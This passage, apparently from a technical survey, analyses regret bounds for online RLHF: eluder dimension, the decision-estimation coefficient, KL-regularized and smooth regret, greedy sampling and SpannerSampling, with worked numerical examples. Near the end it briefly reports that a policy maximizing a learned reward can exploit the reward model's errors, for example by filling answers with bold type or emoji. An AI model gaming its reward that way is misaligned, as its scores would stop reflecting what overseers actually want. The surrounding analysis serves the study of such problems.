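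Single neurons show the same contrast. Foster and Rakhlin note that the eluder dimension is exponential whether the neuron adds to the score or subtracts from it. When the neuron adds, a good output can be hard to find. When it subtracts, only a bad region can be hard to find, and if that region is tiny, a random embedding almost never falls into it. Random play is a terrible strategy for language because most strings are gibberish, so the class of subtracting neurons is useful for testing the measure but does not describe text.

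The optimistic algorithm can also be far from the best one. Foster and Rakhlin demonstrate this by adding a few "cheating" outputs to the password problem. With $10^{500}$ ordinary outputs, 1,661 cheating outputs are enough to identify the password, because each reveals one binary digit of its position by scoring 0 or $-1$. If scores have no noise, a learner can try each cheating output once and then write the password forever, for a total regret of at most 3,322. The optimistic algorithm never tries them because none can score above 0, while any untried ordinary output might score 1. A clarifying question can be similarly useful in conversation, since it may annoy the user slightly but reveal which answer the user wants.

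### A game between regret and information

Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, define a measure that takes the value of information into account. In each round, the learner has a guess $\bar M$ about the distribution of scores for every output. It chooses a probability distribution $p$ over outputs, and an opponent then chooses the true distributions $M$ from the class $\mathcal M$ of possibilities. The learner pays its expected regret but gets a refund for information that would distinguish $M$ from its guess. The *decision-estimation coefficient* (DEC) is the value of this game:

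$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal M,\bar M)=\min_p\max_{M\in\mathcal M}\mathbb E_{y\sim p}\Big[f^M(y_M)-f^M(y)-\gamma\,D_H^2\big(M(y),\bar M(y)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f^M(y)$ is the average score of $y$ under $M$, and $y_M$ is the best output under $M$. The squared Hellinger distance $D_H^2$ measures how easily the two distributions could be told apart from one score. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they have no score in common. The parameter $\gamma$ is how much regret the learner will accept per unit of information.

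The game separates the two classes. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the learner samples the secret output.

| | At most one good output | At most one bad output |
|---|---|---|
| Eluder dimension | $K$ | $K$ |
| Learner's guess | every output scores 0 | every output scores 1 |
| Expected regret if output $i$ is the exception | $1-p_i$ | $p_i$ |
| Expected information | $2p_i$ | $2p_i$ |
| Value of the game | $1-(1+2\gamma)/K$, for $\gamma$ below about $K/2$ | 0, for $\gamma\ge\tfrac12$ |

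In the first class, the opponent chooses the output that the learner is least likely to sample, so the learner's best strategy is to sample uniformly. The value stays close to 1 unless $\gamma$ is comparable to $K$. In the second class, the learner loses something only when it samples the bad output, but that sample also reveals which output is bad, so the coefficient's information term offsets the loss.

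Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound for every algorithm and an upper bound for a particular one. Up to constants and logarithms,

$$\max_{\gamma}\min\{\mathrm{dec}_\gamma\, T,\;\gamma\}\;\lesssim\;\mathrm{Regret}_T\;\lesssim\;\min_{\gamma}\max\{\mathrm{dec}_\gamma\, T,\;\gamma\cdot\mathrm{est}\}$$

where $\mathrm{est}$ is the difficulty of estimating the scores, at most $\ln|\mathcal M|$ for a finite class. Both bounds use a version of the DEC in which the opponent can only choose alternatives close to the guess. For some classes, the unrestricted value is larger than the best achievable regret. For the class with one good output, their theorem gives an expected regret of at least $T/6$ over any run of practical length.

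The upper bound comes from the Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D) algorithm. In each round, it estimates the scores from past data, solves the game with the estimate as the guess, and samples from the resulting distribution. By the definition of the game, the regret in a round is at most $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma$ plus $\gamma$ times the estimation error on the sampled output. The errors sum to at most $\mathrm{est}$, so they add at most $\gamma \cdot \mathrm{est}$ to the total regret. For the lower bound, a positive DEC means that, whatever the learner does, it would lose reward under some possible true scores without getting enough information to notice.

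The two bounds can be far apart. For linear rewards, the DEC gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt{dT}$, but the best achievable regret is of order $d\sqrt T$. With $d=4{,}096$, the lower bound allows average regret to fall below 0.05 after about 1.6 million rounds, while the true rate requires about 7 billion. For a reward model with a million adjustable 16-bit weights, $\mathrm{est}$ could be as large as 11 million. If the DEC shrinks like $1/\gamma$, as it does in the ordinary bandit problem, the upper bound is about 3,300 times the lower one. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) narrows other gaps between the bounds but leaves the factor $\mathrm{est}$ in place.

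### Inverse gap weighting

With $K$ unrelated outputs, the game has a simple approximate solution. Let $\hat f$ be the predicted scores and $\hat y$ the output with the highest prediction. *Inverse gap weighting* samples each output with probability

$$p(y)=\frac{1}{a+2\gamma\big(\hat f(\hat y)-\hat f(y)\big)}$$

where $a$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If four outputs have predicted scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 and $\gamma=20$, their probabilities are about 0.70, 0.18, 0.07 and 0.04. Foster and Rakhlin prove that, for any predictions and any true scores,

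$$\text{expected regret}\;\le\;\frac K\gamma+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{y\sim p}\big[(\hat f(y)-f^\star(y))^2\big]$$

The factor of $K$ comes partly from exploration. Choosing an output whose predicted score is $g$ below the best incurs a loss of $g$ and has probability at most $1/(2\gamma g)$, so that output adds at most $1/(2\gamma)$ to the expected loss, however large $g$ is. But $K-1$ outputs can each add this much. SquareCB, which uses this rule with a regression model, has regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln|\mathcal F|}$. If it had to choose among all possible texts, it would mostly write gibberish unless $\gamma$ were comparable to $K$, because only then would it put even half its probability on the text with the best predicted score.

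SquareCB is much more useful when each prompt comes with a short list of outputs. Foster and Rakhlin consider a million prompts with two possible answers each. The first answer always scores 0.5 and the second always scores 0, but for each prompt the learner must allow for the scores being 0 and 1 instead. An optimistic learner tries the second answer on every new prompt and loses 500,000 in total. SquareCB's bound is about 5,300, ignoring constants, because after enough prompts the algorithm relies on the prediction that the first answer is better. Companies already use SquareCB for problems with short lists, and it ships in Vowpal Wabbit, the software behind Microsoft's Azure Personalizer.

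A language model can generate the short list. Suppose it samples 16 answers to each prompt, and SquareCB sends one and receives a score only for that answer. If the learner refits only the last layer of a reward model, with 4,096 weights of 16 bits, the bound on average regret falls below 0.05 after about 290 million rounds, again ignoring constants. With a million adjustable weights, this takes about 71 billion rounds. These figures hold for any reward network, including one with an exponential eluder dimension, as long as some setting of the weights predicts the overseer's average scores. But regret is now measured only against the best of the 16 sampled answers.

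### Values for real reward models

To apply either measure to RLHF, a developer needs its value for the reward model in use, which recent theory leaves unspecified. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove a regret bound of order $\eta\,d_{\mathcal R}\ln(N_{\mathcal R}T)$ for training with a KL penalty, where $N_{\mathcal R}$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $d_{\mathcal R}$ is a version of the eluder dimension. They illustrate the underlying measure of uncertainty with linear rewards. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) also treats the eluder dimension of a finite class as a separate quantity that depends on the model. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, note that the eluder dimension can be large for rich classes and prove a bound that avoids it but has an extra factor of $e^{2\eta}$.

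No one seems to have established the eluder dimension or the DEC for the rewards of a real language model. Without such a value, a developer can't use a logarithmic bound like that of Zhao and colleagues to judge whether five million training episodes are enough. If $d_{\mathcal R}$ is close to $K$, the bound is vacuous even though it grows only with $\ln T$.

Part of the difficulty is that both measures are worst cases. A researcher could show that the eluder dimension is large by finding a long list of texts where, at each step, reward models agree on the earlier texts but disagree about the next one, but showing that it is small requires an argument about every possible list. It would be easier to measure uncertainty along one actual run. Zhao and colleagues' version does this by summing, over the rounds, how strongly two reward functions can disagree about the new output relative to their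 disagreement on past ones. For a frozen embedding, a developer can bound this sum from logged texts using the determinant from the linear analysis. For a full network, the developer would have to search for the two functions that disagree most, and an imperfect search would underestimate the uncertainty.

The eluder dimension is easy to bound for a small class. With 64 fixed reward models, it is at most 63, and the optimistic bound on average regret falls below 0.05 after about 105,000 rounds, ignoring constants. This regret is measured against the best of all $K$ outputs, a much stronger standard than the best of 64 checkpoints. But the guarantee holds only if one of the 64 reward models correctly predicts the overseer's average score for every possible text. Allowing more reward functions makes this more plausible, but a class flexible enough to contain the true one may also be able to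 represent a password.

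## KL regularization and coverage by the reference model

A reward class that can represent a password makes the bandit bound vacuous because the comparator outputs the password in every round. With KL regularization, the comparator is instead the policy that maximizes the penalized objective $J_\beta$, and it hardly ever outputs a text that the reference model almost never outputs. A learner that never finds the password then has almost no regret. Several recent papers prove that regret on this objective grows only like $\ln T$, and one proves that a related kind of regret stops growing.

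### The regularized optimum

Fix a prompt and write $\eta=1/\beta$. Because $r=\beta\ln e^{\eta r}$, the reward and the penalty fit inside a single logarithm:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}}{\pi(y)}=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star)$$

$$\pi^\star(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}$$

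The divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^\star$, so $\pi^\star$ is the unique optimum. We obtain it by multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of $\eta$ times the score, then rescaling to sum to 1. Any other policy falls short of the optimum by exactly $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^\star)$, and the sum of these shortfalls over all rounds is the *regularized regret*.

Here is the optimum for four outputs at $\beta=0.1$.

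| Output | Reference probability | Score | $e^{10r}$ | Probability under $\pi^\star$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 148 | 0.447 |
| B | 0.299 | 0.6 | 403 | 0.519 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.9 | 8,103 | 0.035 |
| D | $10^{-12}$ | 1 | 22,026 | $9.5\times10^{-11}$ |

The average score rises from 0.53 under the reference model to 0.57 under $\pi^\star$. Output D becomes 95 times as likely but still almost never appears. By definition, $\pi^\star$ has zero regularized regret, even though a policy that always outputs D would score 1.

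### Why ordinary sampling explores

If scores lie between 0 and 1, then $e^{\eta r}$ lies between 1 and $e^\eta$, and so does its average $Z$. The ratio $\pi^\star(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ therefore lies between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^\eta$ for every text and every such reward function. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) bases its analysis on this fact.

The *coverage coefficient* of a regularized optimum, meaning the largest such ratio, is at most $e^\eta$, or 22,026 at $\beta=0.1$, however many texts are possible. (The coverability of the whole class of such policies is therefore at most $e^\eta$ too.)

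Any two policies of this form give each text probabilities within a factor of $e^{2\eta}$ of each other, or about $5\times10^8$. If the true optimum writes some text 1% of the time, a learner that samples from the optimum for its own reward estimates writes that text with probability at least $2\times10^{-11}$, even if those estimates are badly wrong. This minimum is very low, but an ordinary bandit learner has none and can stop sampling the best output entirely. With the penalty, the learner keeps collecting data on every text that matters to its regret, without deliberate exploration.

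### Small errors cost very little

The penalty also keeps the loss from small scoring errors low. Suppose two outputs have equal scores and equal reference probabilities, but the learner overrates one of them by 0.1. At $\beta=0.1$, it produces that output 73% of the time instead of 50%, and its regularized loss is 0.011. With an error of 0.01, the loss is only 0.000125. The loss grows roughly with $\eta$ times the square of the error, because the objective is flat at its maximum and curves downward on both sides.

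Ordinary bandit proofs add up the errors themselves. KL regularization lets the proof add up their squares instead, which changes the bound's growth from $\sqrt T$ to $\ln T$. For linear rewards with 4,096 dimensions, the squared uncertainties sum to at most about 83,000 over 100 million rounds, while the uncertainties can sum to about 2.9 million. Lee and colleagues show that any strongly convex penalty, not just the KL divergence, provides the necessary curvature.

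### Sampling in two stages

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) used the curvature to show that a learner can get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum with a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. The algorithm first samples answers from the reference model, fits a reward function to the scores and computes an intermediate policy that is optimal for that function. It then samples more answers from this policy and refits the reward function to all the data.

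Up to constants, the two stages take $\eta^2D^2\ln N$ and $(\eta/\varepsilon)\ln N$ samples, where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions. Any two candidates have a largest squared disagreement on any text and an average squared disagreement on texts from the reference model. $D^2$ is the highest ratio of the first to the second over all pairs. If $D^2$ is low, two functions that agree on texts typical of the reference model can't differ much on any other text.

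The first stage makes the estimated reward accurate to within $\beta$ on every text. The intermediate policy is then within a factor of $e^4\approx55$ of any policy the second stage needs to consider, so its samples cover the optimum well. After that, the number of samples needed for each further gain in accuracy no longer depends on $D^2$.

For linear rewards, $D^2$ can be as low as order $d$ if the reference model covers the embedding space as evenly as possible. In that case, with $d=4{,}096$, 16-bit weights, $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the first stage takes about 19 billion samples and the second about 9 million. Reference models are trained to write well, so a real one probably covers the space less evenly and needs a longer first stage. In the password problem, $D^2$ is at least $K/2$ for any reference model, because at least one pair of passwords has a combined probability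 of at most $2/K$.

The same paper considers two conditions on policies instead of reward functions. The global coefficient is the largest ratio between the probability any policy assigns to an output and the probability the reference model assigns to it. For text it is at least $K$, since one possible policy always writes the text with the lowest probability under the reference model.

The local coefficient includes only policies within a KL divergence of $2\eta$ from the reference model, or 20 at $\beta=0.1$. This restriction also allows enormous ratios. A policy could copy the reference model except for writing one text of probability $10^{-500}$ about 1.7% of the time. Its divergence is about 20, but its coverage coefficient is around $10^{498}$, because KL divergence averages only the logarithm of the ratio. The limit of $e^\eta$ holds because of the particular form of the regularized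 optimum, and closeness in KL divergence isn't enough to guarantee it.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $\ln N\cdot\min\{\eta/\varepsilon,\,1/\varepsilon^2\}$ for small $\varepsilon$. The faster rate therefore helps only when the required accuracy $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\beta$. All these results cover only the final policy, not losses during training.

### Logarithmic regret with optimism

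In 2025, Zhao and colleagues removed the coverage assumption and bounded cumulative regret. Their algorithm, KL-UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimated score and samples from the regularized optimum for these optimistic scores. Its regret is at most of order $\eta\,d_{\mathcal R}\ln(NT)$, where $d_{\mathcal R}$ is the eluder dimension. Earlier proofs for the same objective dropped the KL terms partway through and summed the bonuses, which gave a bound of order $\sqrt T$. Zhao and colleagues keep those terms, so they can sum the squared bonuses instead, and the eluder dimension limits that sum.

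Even with the bonus, the learner stays close to the reference model. The estimate and the bonus are each at most 1, so no text becomes more than $e^{2\eta}$ times as likely as it is under the reference model. OFUL, the optimistic algorithm for linear rewards, has no such limit and may choose gibberish whose embedding points in a direction with little data.

For a frozen embedding with 4,096 dimensions and 16-bit weights, the logarithmic bound on average regularized regret falls below 0.05 after about 1.5 trillion rounds, ignoring constants. Wang and colleagues prove a second bound for KL-UCB, of order $\sqrt{d_{\mathcal R}\,T\ln(NT)}$, which doesn't depend on the penalty and falls below 0.05 after about 3 trillion rounds. The logarithmic bound only halves the number of rounds because 0.05 is half of $\beta$. For an average regret of 0.001, it would require about 100 times fewer rounds than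 the second bound.

### Greedy sampling

Wu and colleagues dropped the bonus. In each round of their algorithm, the current policy and the reference model each write an answer, and a person says which is better. The learner then refits its estimate and switches to the regularized optimum for that estimate. This greedy method also has regret of order $\ln T$, but the bound still contains the eluder dimension. The regret counts only the trained policy's answers, so it excludes any harm done by the reference model's answers.

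The bound in their theorem has a factor of $e^\eta$ but omits other factors that depend on $\eta$. Wang and colleagues traced the full proof and found a factor of $\eta e^{2\eta}$ for preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model. For general preferences, which need not come from scores, they found a term of $\eta^3e^{9\eta}$, or about $10^{42}$ at $\beta=0.1$. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, which used $\eta=1$ and six possible actions, greedy sampling learned at about the same rate as the optimistic methods, with slightly higher regret.

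In September 2026, Wang and colleagues proved a bound for greedy sampling that doesn't contain the eluder dimension. For a learner that receives scores and has $N$ candidate reward functions, one of them correct, the regularized regret is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of order

$$\eta\,e^{2\eta}\,\ln T\,\ln\frac{NT}{\delta}$$

The first of the proof's three steps uses the curvature to show that the regret in round $t$ is at most $\eta S_t$. Here $S_t$ is the average squared error of the current reward estimate over texts drawn from a policy $\pi'_t$, which is the regularized optimum for some blend of the estimated and true rewards.

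The second step bounds $S_t$ using past data. Least-squares regression keeps the total expected squared error under all past policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_{t-1}$ to at most $72\ln(2NT^3/\delta)$. But $\pi'_t$ gives no text more than $e^{2\eta}$ times its probability under any of those policies, so $S_t$ is at most $e^{2\eta}$ times the error under each one. Averaging over the $t-1$ past rounds gives

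$$S_t\le\frac{72\,e^{2\eta}}{t-1}\ln\frac{2NT^3}{\delta}$$

Finally, summing $1/(t-1)$ over all rounds gives at most $1+\ln T$, and multiplying by $\eta$ completes the proof.

This argument does not need to count surprises, because any output the current policy might write could also have been sampled in every past round. It also works for a reward class with a hidden password. The password's probability under any of these policies is at most $e^\eta$ times its reference probability, so an error in its score barely affects $S_t$.

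The drawback is the factor $e^{2\eta}$. At $\beta=0.1$, even with only 64 candidate reward functions, the bound on average regret takes about $10^{14}$ rounds to fall below 0.05, ignoring constants, compared with about 105,000 for the optimistic bound on ordinary regret. In the linear example at 100 million rounds, greedy sampling has a better bound than KL-UCB only if $\beta$ is above about 0.24.

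Wang and colleagues tested this trade-off with three prompts, three actions and five candidate reward functions, varying $\eta$ from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than KL-UCB when the penalty was strong or moderate. When the penalty was weak, the greedy policy could stay concentrated on a bad action, and KL-UCB eventually did better. An experiment with only three actions can't show how either method performs in a vast output space.

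### Regret that stops growing

Kang (2026) proves in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods* that regret can stop growing for greedy training on preferences if it is measured as *temperature-zero regret*. In each round, this is the gap between the best true reward and the true reward of the text with the highest estimated reward, regardless of what the model actually sampled. The name refers to the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are.

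The result assumes a compact class of reward functions and a fixed minimum gap between the best text and the runner-up on almost every prompt. Each wrong choice of top text then adds at least a fixed amount of regret, and evidence of the error appears in the preference data at some minimum rate. As data accumulate, the chance of a wrong choice falls exponentially, so the expected total regret stays finite.

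Kang attributes the logarithmic growth of regularized regret to the policy's deliberate randomness, but this explains only part of it, since $\pi^\star$ is just as random and has no regularized regret. Small errors in the estimated scores can shift probabilities without changing which text ranks first, and these shifts add to regularized regret but not to temperature-zero regret.

The constant can be enormous. The bound contains a factor of $e^{4\eta Bs}$, where $B$ is the largest reward in absolute value and $s$ is the number of answers a person compares at once. With $\beta=0.1$, $B=1$ and pairs of answers, the factor is about $5\times10^{34}$. The bound also grows with the inverse square of the smallest difference in average preference loss from a wrong choice. If two reward functions disagree only about a text with reference probability $10^{-12}$, this difference is of order $10^{-12}$,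 which multiplies the bound by another $10^{24}$. A bound with such a large constant allows failure in every round of any practical run, as does the bound of $K$ on total regret in the noiseless password problem.

Temperature-zero regret is also the wrong measure for an argument about harm unless the developer deploys only the top-ranked text, because a model that samples its answers can do harm with any of them.

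### When K returns

The bounds for general reward classes contain $\ln N$, which is proportional to $K$ when scores are unrelated. Two examples show how much depends on the rewards. In both, the reference model spreads its probability evenly over $10^{500}$ texts, the prompt never changes, scores have no noise, and $\beta=0.1$.

| | One secret text scores 1, the rest 0 | A random half of the texts score 1, the rest 0 |
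|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regret of a good learner | almost 1 per round | about 1 in total |
| Regularized regret of a good learner | about $2\times10^{-497}$ per round | about 0.43 per round |

In the password problem, a learner that copies the reference model has almost no regularized regret, because even the optimal policy under the regularized objective almost never outputs the password.

In the other problem, a learner can easily control ordinary regret by repeating the first text that passes. But always writing a single text has a KL divergence of 1,151 from this reference model, which adds a penalty of 115 per round. The regularized optimum instead spreads its probability over the entire passing half. A learner can't imitate it without knowing which texts pass, and it discovers almost none of them in a practical run.

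Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that this dependence on $K$ is unavoidable without structure. The worst-case regularized regret is at least of order $\eta K\ln T$, and KL-UCB achieves $\eta K(\ln T)^2$ up to other logarithmic factors. If $\eta$ exceeds $\sqrt{T/K}$, the penalty is too weak to matter and the rate returns to $\sqrt{KT}$, as in an ordinary bandit. With $10^{500}$ texts and any practical $T$, $\sqrt{T/K}$ is almost zero, so any penalty a developer might use counts as weak.

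### What the regularized comparator leaves out

To turn regularized regret into ordinary regret, compare $\pi^\star$ with the policy that always writes the best text, $y^\star$. The optimum must do at least as well on $J_\beta$, and its average score is at least its value of $J_\beta$, so

$$\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}[r]\;\ge\;J_\beta(\pi^\star)\;\ge\;r(y^\star)-\beta\ln\frac1{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^\star)}$$

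A learner with zero regularized regret can therefore lose up to $\beta\ln(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^\star))$ per round compared with the best text. If $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^\star)=10^{-12}$ and $\beta=0.1$, this bound is about 2.8, which is vacuous because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The actual loss can be almost as large as the scale allows. If $y^\star$ has reference probability $10^{-12}$, the regularized optimum writes it at most about $2\times10^{-8}$ of the time. If all other texts score 0, this policy loses nearly 1 per round. More training doesn't reduce the loss, because the learner is converging to this policy.

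Judging the reference model by the probability of one exact text is too strict, because even an ordinary text of 100 tokens, each with probability ½, has a probability of about $8\times10^{-31}$. Most tasks have many good answers, and the same argument works for a set $G$ of them. Replacing the policy that always writes $y^\star$ with the reference model restricted to $G$ gives a gap of $\beta\ln(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(G))$. At $\beta=0.1$, the gap is 0.23 if the reference model writes a good answer one time in ten, and 0.69 if it does so one time in a thousand. Below about one in 22,000, the gap exceeds 1 and the guarantee is vacuous.

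Weakening the penalty shrinks the gap but makes the bound for greedy sampling much worse.

| $\beta$ | Factor $e^{2\eta}$ in the greedy bound | Gap if good answers have probability 0.01 | Gap if they have probability $10^{-12}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 28 |
| 0.2 | 22,026 | 0.92 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | $5\times10^8$ | 0.46 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | $7\times10^{86}$ | 0.046 | 0.28 |

If the gap must be at most $g$, then $\beta=g/\ln(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(G))$, and the factor $e^{2\eta}$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(G)^{-2/g}$. For $g=0.05$, this factor is $10^{80}$ when good answers have probability 0.01, and $10^{480}$ when they have probability $10^{-12}$. KL-UCB avoids the exponential factor because its regret grows only linearly in $\eta$, but its bound contains the eluder dimension, which may be close to $K$ for a flexible reward network. In training runs without a KL penalty, $\eta$ is infinite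 and the greedy theorem gives no useful bound.

### Choosing a weaker comparator openly

*Smooth regret* also uses a weaker comparator, but its definition specifies exactly how much weaker. *Contextual Bandits with Smooth Regret* (Zhu and Mineiro, 2022) fixes a base distribution and a number $h$ between 0 and 1. The comparator is the best distribution that gives no output more than $1/h$ times its base probability. This comparator can't concentrate on a single rare output, so the password problem becomes harmless. The idea builds on *Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (2019), which replaced each action with a distribution over actions to avoid assuming that similar actions have similar losses.

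With the reference model as the base, the comparator earns the average score of the best fraction $h$ of the reference model's answers. In the example with four outputs and $h=0.001$, the comparator writes C almost every time and earns 0.9, while $\pi^\star$ earns 0.57. The comparator is also at least as good as sampling $1/h$ answers from the reference model and returning the best one, because picking the best of $n$ samples makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely as it is under the reference model.

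Zhu and Mineiro's algorithm, SmoothIGW, adapts inverse gap weighting. It draws one answer from the base distribution and sends it with probability $1/(1+h\gamma g)$, where $g$ is how far its predicted score falls below the highest predicted score and $\gamma$ controls exploration. Otherwise it sends the text with the highest predicted score. The smooth regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{4T\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}}{h}}$$

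where $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}$ is the extra squared error of the regression compared with the best reward function in the class, and is of order $\ln N$ for a finite class. The number of outputs does not appear, and $1/h$ takes its place. Zhu and Mineiro show that this dependence on $h$ is the best possible in general, since smooth regret becomes ordinary regret when the base is uniform and $h=1/K$.

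With $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}=\ln N$ for a last layer of 4,096 16-bit weights, the bound guarantees average smooth regret below 0.05 after about 730 million rounds for $h=0.1$, 73 billion for $h=0.001$ and $7\times10^{19}$ for $h=10^{-12}$. Competing with rarer answers takes more rounds, but the number grows only in proportion to $1/h$.

The guarantee for regularized regret leaves a gap of up to $\beta\ln(1/h)$ per round against the same comparator, however long training lasts, whereas smooth regret has no such gap. But SmoothIGW has to find the text with the highest predicted score among all $K$, and that text may be far from anything the reference model would write.

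### Whether staying close is the goal

One argument for the regularized comparator is that a developer shouldn't want the text with the highest score. Zhao and colleagues' 2024 paper observes that human ratings cover only a tiny fraction of possible answers. A policy that maximizes a learned reward without constraint may exploit its errors, for example by filling answers with bold type or emoji. Their 2025 paper adds that such training can damage abilities the model already had. If the reward model is reliable only near the reference model, a policy's low score relative to some distant text may reflect the reward model's mistakes more than the policy's quality.

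The limit of $e^\eta$ also offers some protection. Suppose a harmful text has reference probability $10^{-12}$ and the reward model mistakenly gives it the maximum score. At $\beta=0.1$, the regularized optimum produces it at most about twice in 100 million decisions. Without the penalty, the optimum could produce it every time.

Zhao and colleagues also note that large models have improved substantially after only tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps, which they see as consistent with logarithmic regret. This is weak evidence for the theorem, because its bound is far from informative at that scale and models also improve when trained without the KL penalty.

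A policy that is good under the regularized objective may still be poor by the overseer's standards. Ji and colleagues caution that an algorithm with logarithmic regularized regret "might not achieve optimal ordinary cumulative regret". Christiano's low-stakes argument requires an aligned comparator, and whether $\pi^\star$ is aligned depends on what the reference model already does.

Suppose the reference model makes a mistake in 2% of decisions, each mistake costs \$10, and the reward is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for a mistake. If every prompt carries the same 2% risk, the regularized optimum at $\beta=0.1$ makes a mistake about once in a million decisions, which costs about \$930 over 100 million decisions. But if the mistakes all come from 2% of prompts, on which the reference model gives acceptable answers a total probability of $10^{-12}$, the optimum still fails on almost all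 of them and loses \$20 million over the same number of decisions. A learner that matches the optimum exactly has zero regularized regret in both cases.

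## Algorithms that explore on purpose, and what they cost

Greedy sampling learns from answers produced by the policy's own randomness, which theorists call *passive exploration*. The bound for greedy sampling becomes extremely large when the penalty is weak. In *active exploration*, the learner chooses which outputs to score partly for the information they would give, as OFUL and KL-UCB do with their bonuses. This can greatly reduce the number of scores needed, but the learner may have to generate an enormous number of texts to find the ones worth scoring.

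Suppose a reference model writes a good answer to some prompt once in 10,000 attempts. Generating an answer costs a tenth of a cent, and having a person grade it costs \$10. A passive learner sends every answer to the grader and spends about \$100,000 before it finds a good one. Suppose also that rewards are linear, that grades have no noise, and that the embeddings of ordinary answers span 50 directions while the good answer points in a 51st. An active learner generates the same 10,000 answers for \$10 but asks for a grade only when an embedding lies outside the span of those already graded. It needs at most 51 grades, so grading costs at most \$510.

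### Separate budgets for scores and samples

In their 2025 paper on the role of the base model, Foster and colleagues count these costs separately. The learner can buy a score for a text, or it can call a *sampling oracle*, which takes a prompt and returns one text with its embedding. A weak oracle samples only from the reference model. A strong oracle can also sample from any policy of the form

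$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)/\beta}$$

These policies are the regularized optima for linear rewards, and they roughly describe a language model with all but its last layer frozen. The learner's final policy must come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value of $J_\beta$.

Let $R_{\max}$ be the range of the rewards and $C$ the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy. Unless the learner scores at least an eighth of all possible outputs, the number of sampling calls it needs in the worst case is at least of order

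$$\min\{C,\;e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\}$$

The proof uses a problem with one good text, which the reference model rarely produces. A policy $\pi_\theta$ is also unlikely to produce it unless $\theta$ already points almost exactly in the right direction. The learner can find the text by searching over directions, which takes a number of calls exponential in the dimension $d$, or by sampling about $C$ texts from the reference model.

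This simple form of the bound requires $d\ge\beta^{-3}$. For $R_{\max}=1$, the full theorem gives $\min\{e^{\beta^2d/2},e^{1/(2\beta)},C\}$. With $d=4{,}096$, this is at most about 3,000 calls for any $\beta$, ignoring constants. But a learner with only the weak oracle cannot search through directions, and a text with reference probability $p$ takes about $1/p$ draws to appear.

Passive methods also need this many scores. Online DPO, for example, draws two answers from the current policy in each round and has both scored, so it uses as many scores as answers. The same lower bound therefore applies to the number of scores it needs, even in a fixed small dimension.

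### How SpannerSampling keeps the number of scores low

Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses only the weak oracle. In its first stage, it draws many pairs of answers from the reference model for each prompt. It computes the difference between the two embeddings in each pair and uses the same matrix as OFUL to measure how unfamiliar that direction is. When the unfamiliarity exceeds a threshold, it requests scores for both answers and moves on to the next prompt. The determinant argument from the linear analysis limits how many times it requests scores, however many pairs it draws.

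In the second stage, the algorithm repeatedly fits a linear reward to all scores so far and samples new answers, favouring those with a high fitted reward. It uses *rejection sampling* to do so. It draws a text from the reference model, keeps it with a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, where $\hat r$ is the text's estimated advantage over another reference answer, and otherwise draws again. An inaccurate estimate could be high for extremely rare texts, which would take far too many draws to find. SpannerSampling therefore sets the estimated advantage to zero in directions that the first stage did not cover. An accepted answer then takes about $C$ draws, up to logarithmic factors.

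Up to constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs

$$\frac{R_{\max}^2\,d^2}{\beta\min\{\varepsilon,\beta\}}\ \text{scores}\qquad\text{and}\qquad C\,\frac{R_{\max}^2}{\beta^2}\,(\text{number of scores})^2\ \text{samples}$$

The number of scores does not depend on $C$. The number of samples is proportional to $C$, as the lower bound requires, but it also contains the square of the number of scores. Here are the totals for $d=4{,}096$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$ when coverage is as poor as possible, so that $C=e^{1/\beta}$.

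| $\beta$ | Scores a passive learner may need, at least | Scores for SpannerSampling | Samples for SpannerSampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 3.4 billion | $2\times10^{25}$ |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 6.7 billion | $9\times10^{30}$ |
| 0.02 | $5\times10^{21}$ | 42 billion | $2\times10^{46}$ |

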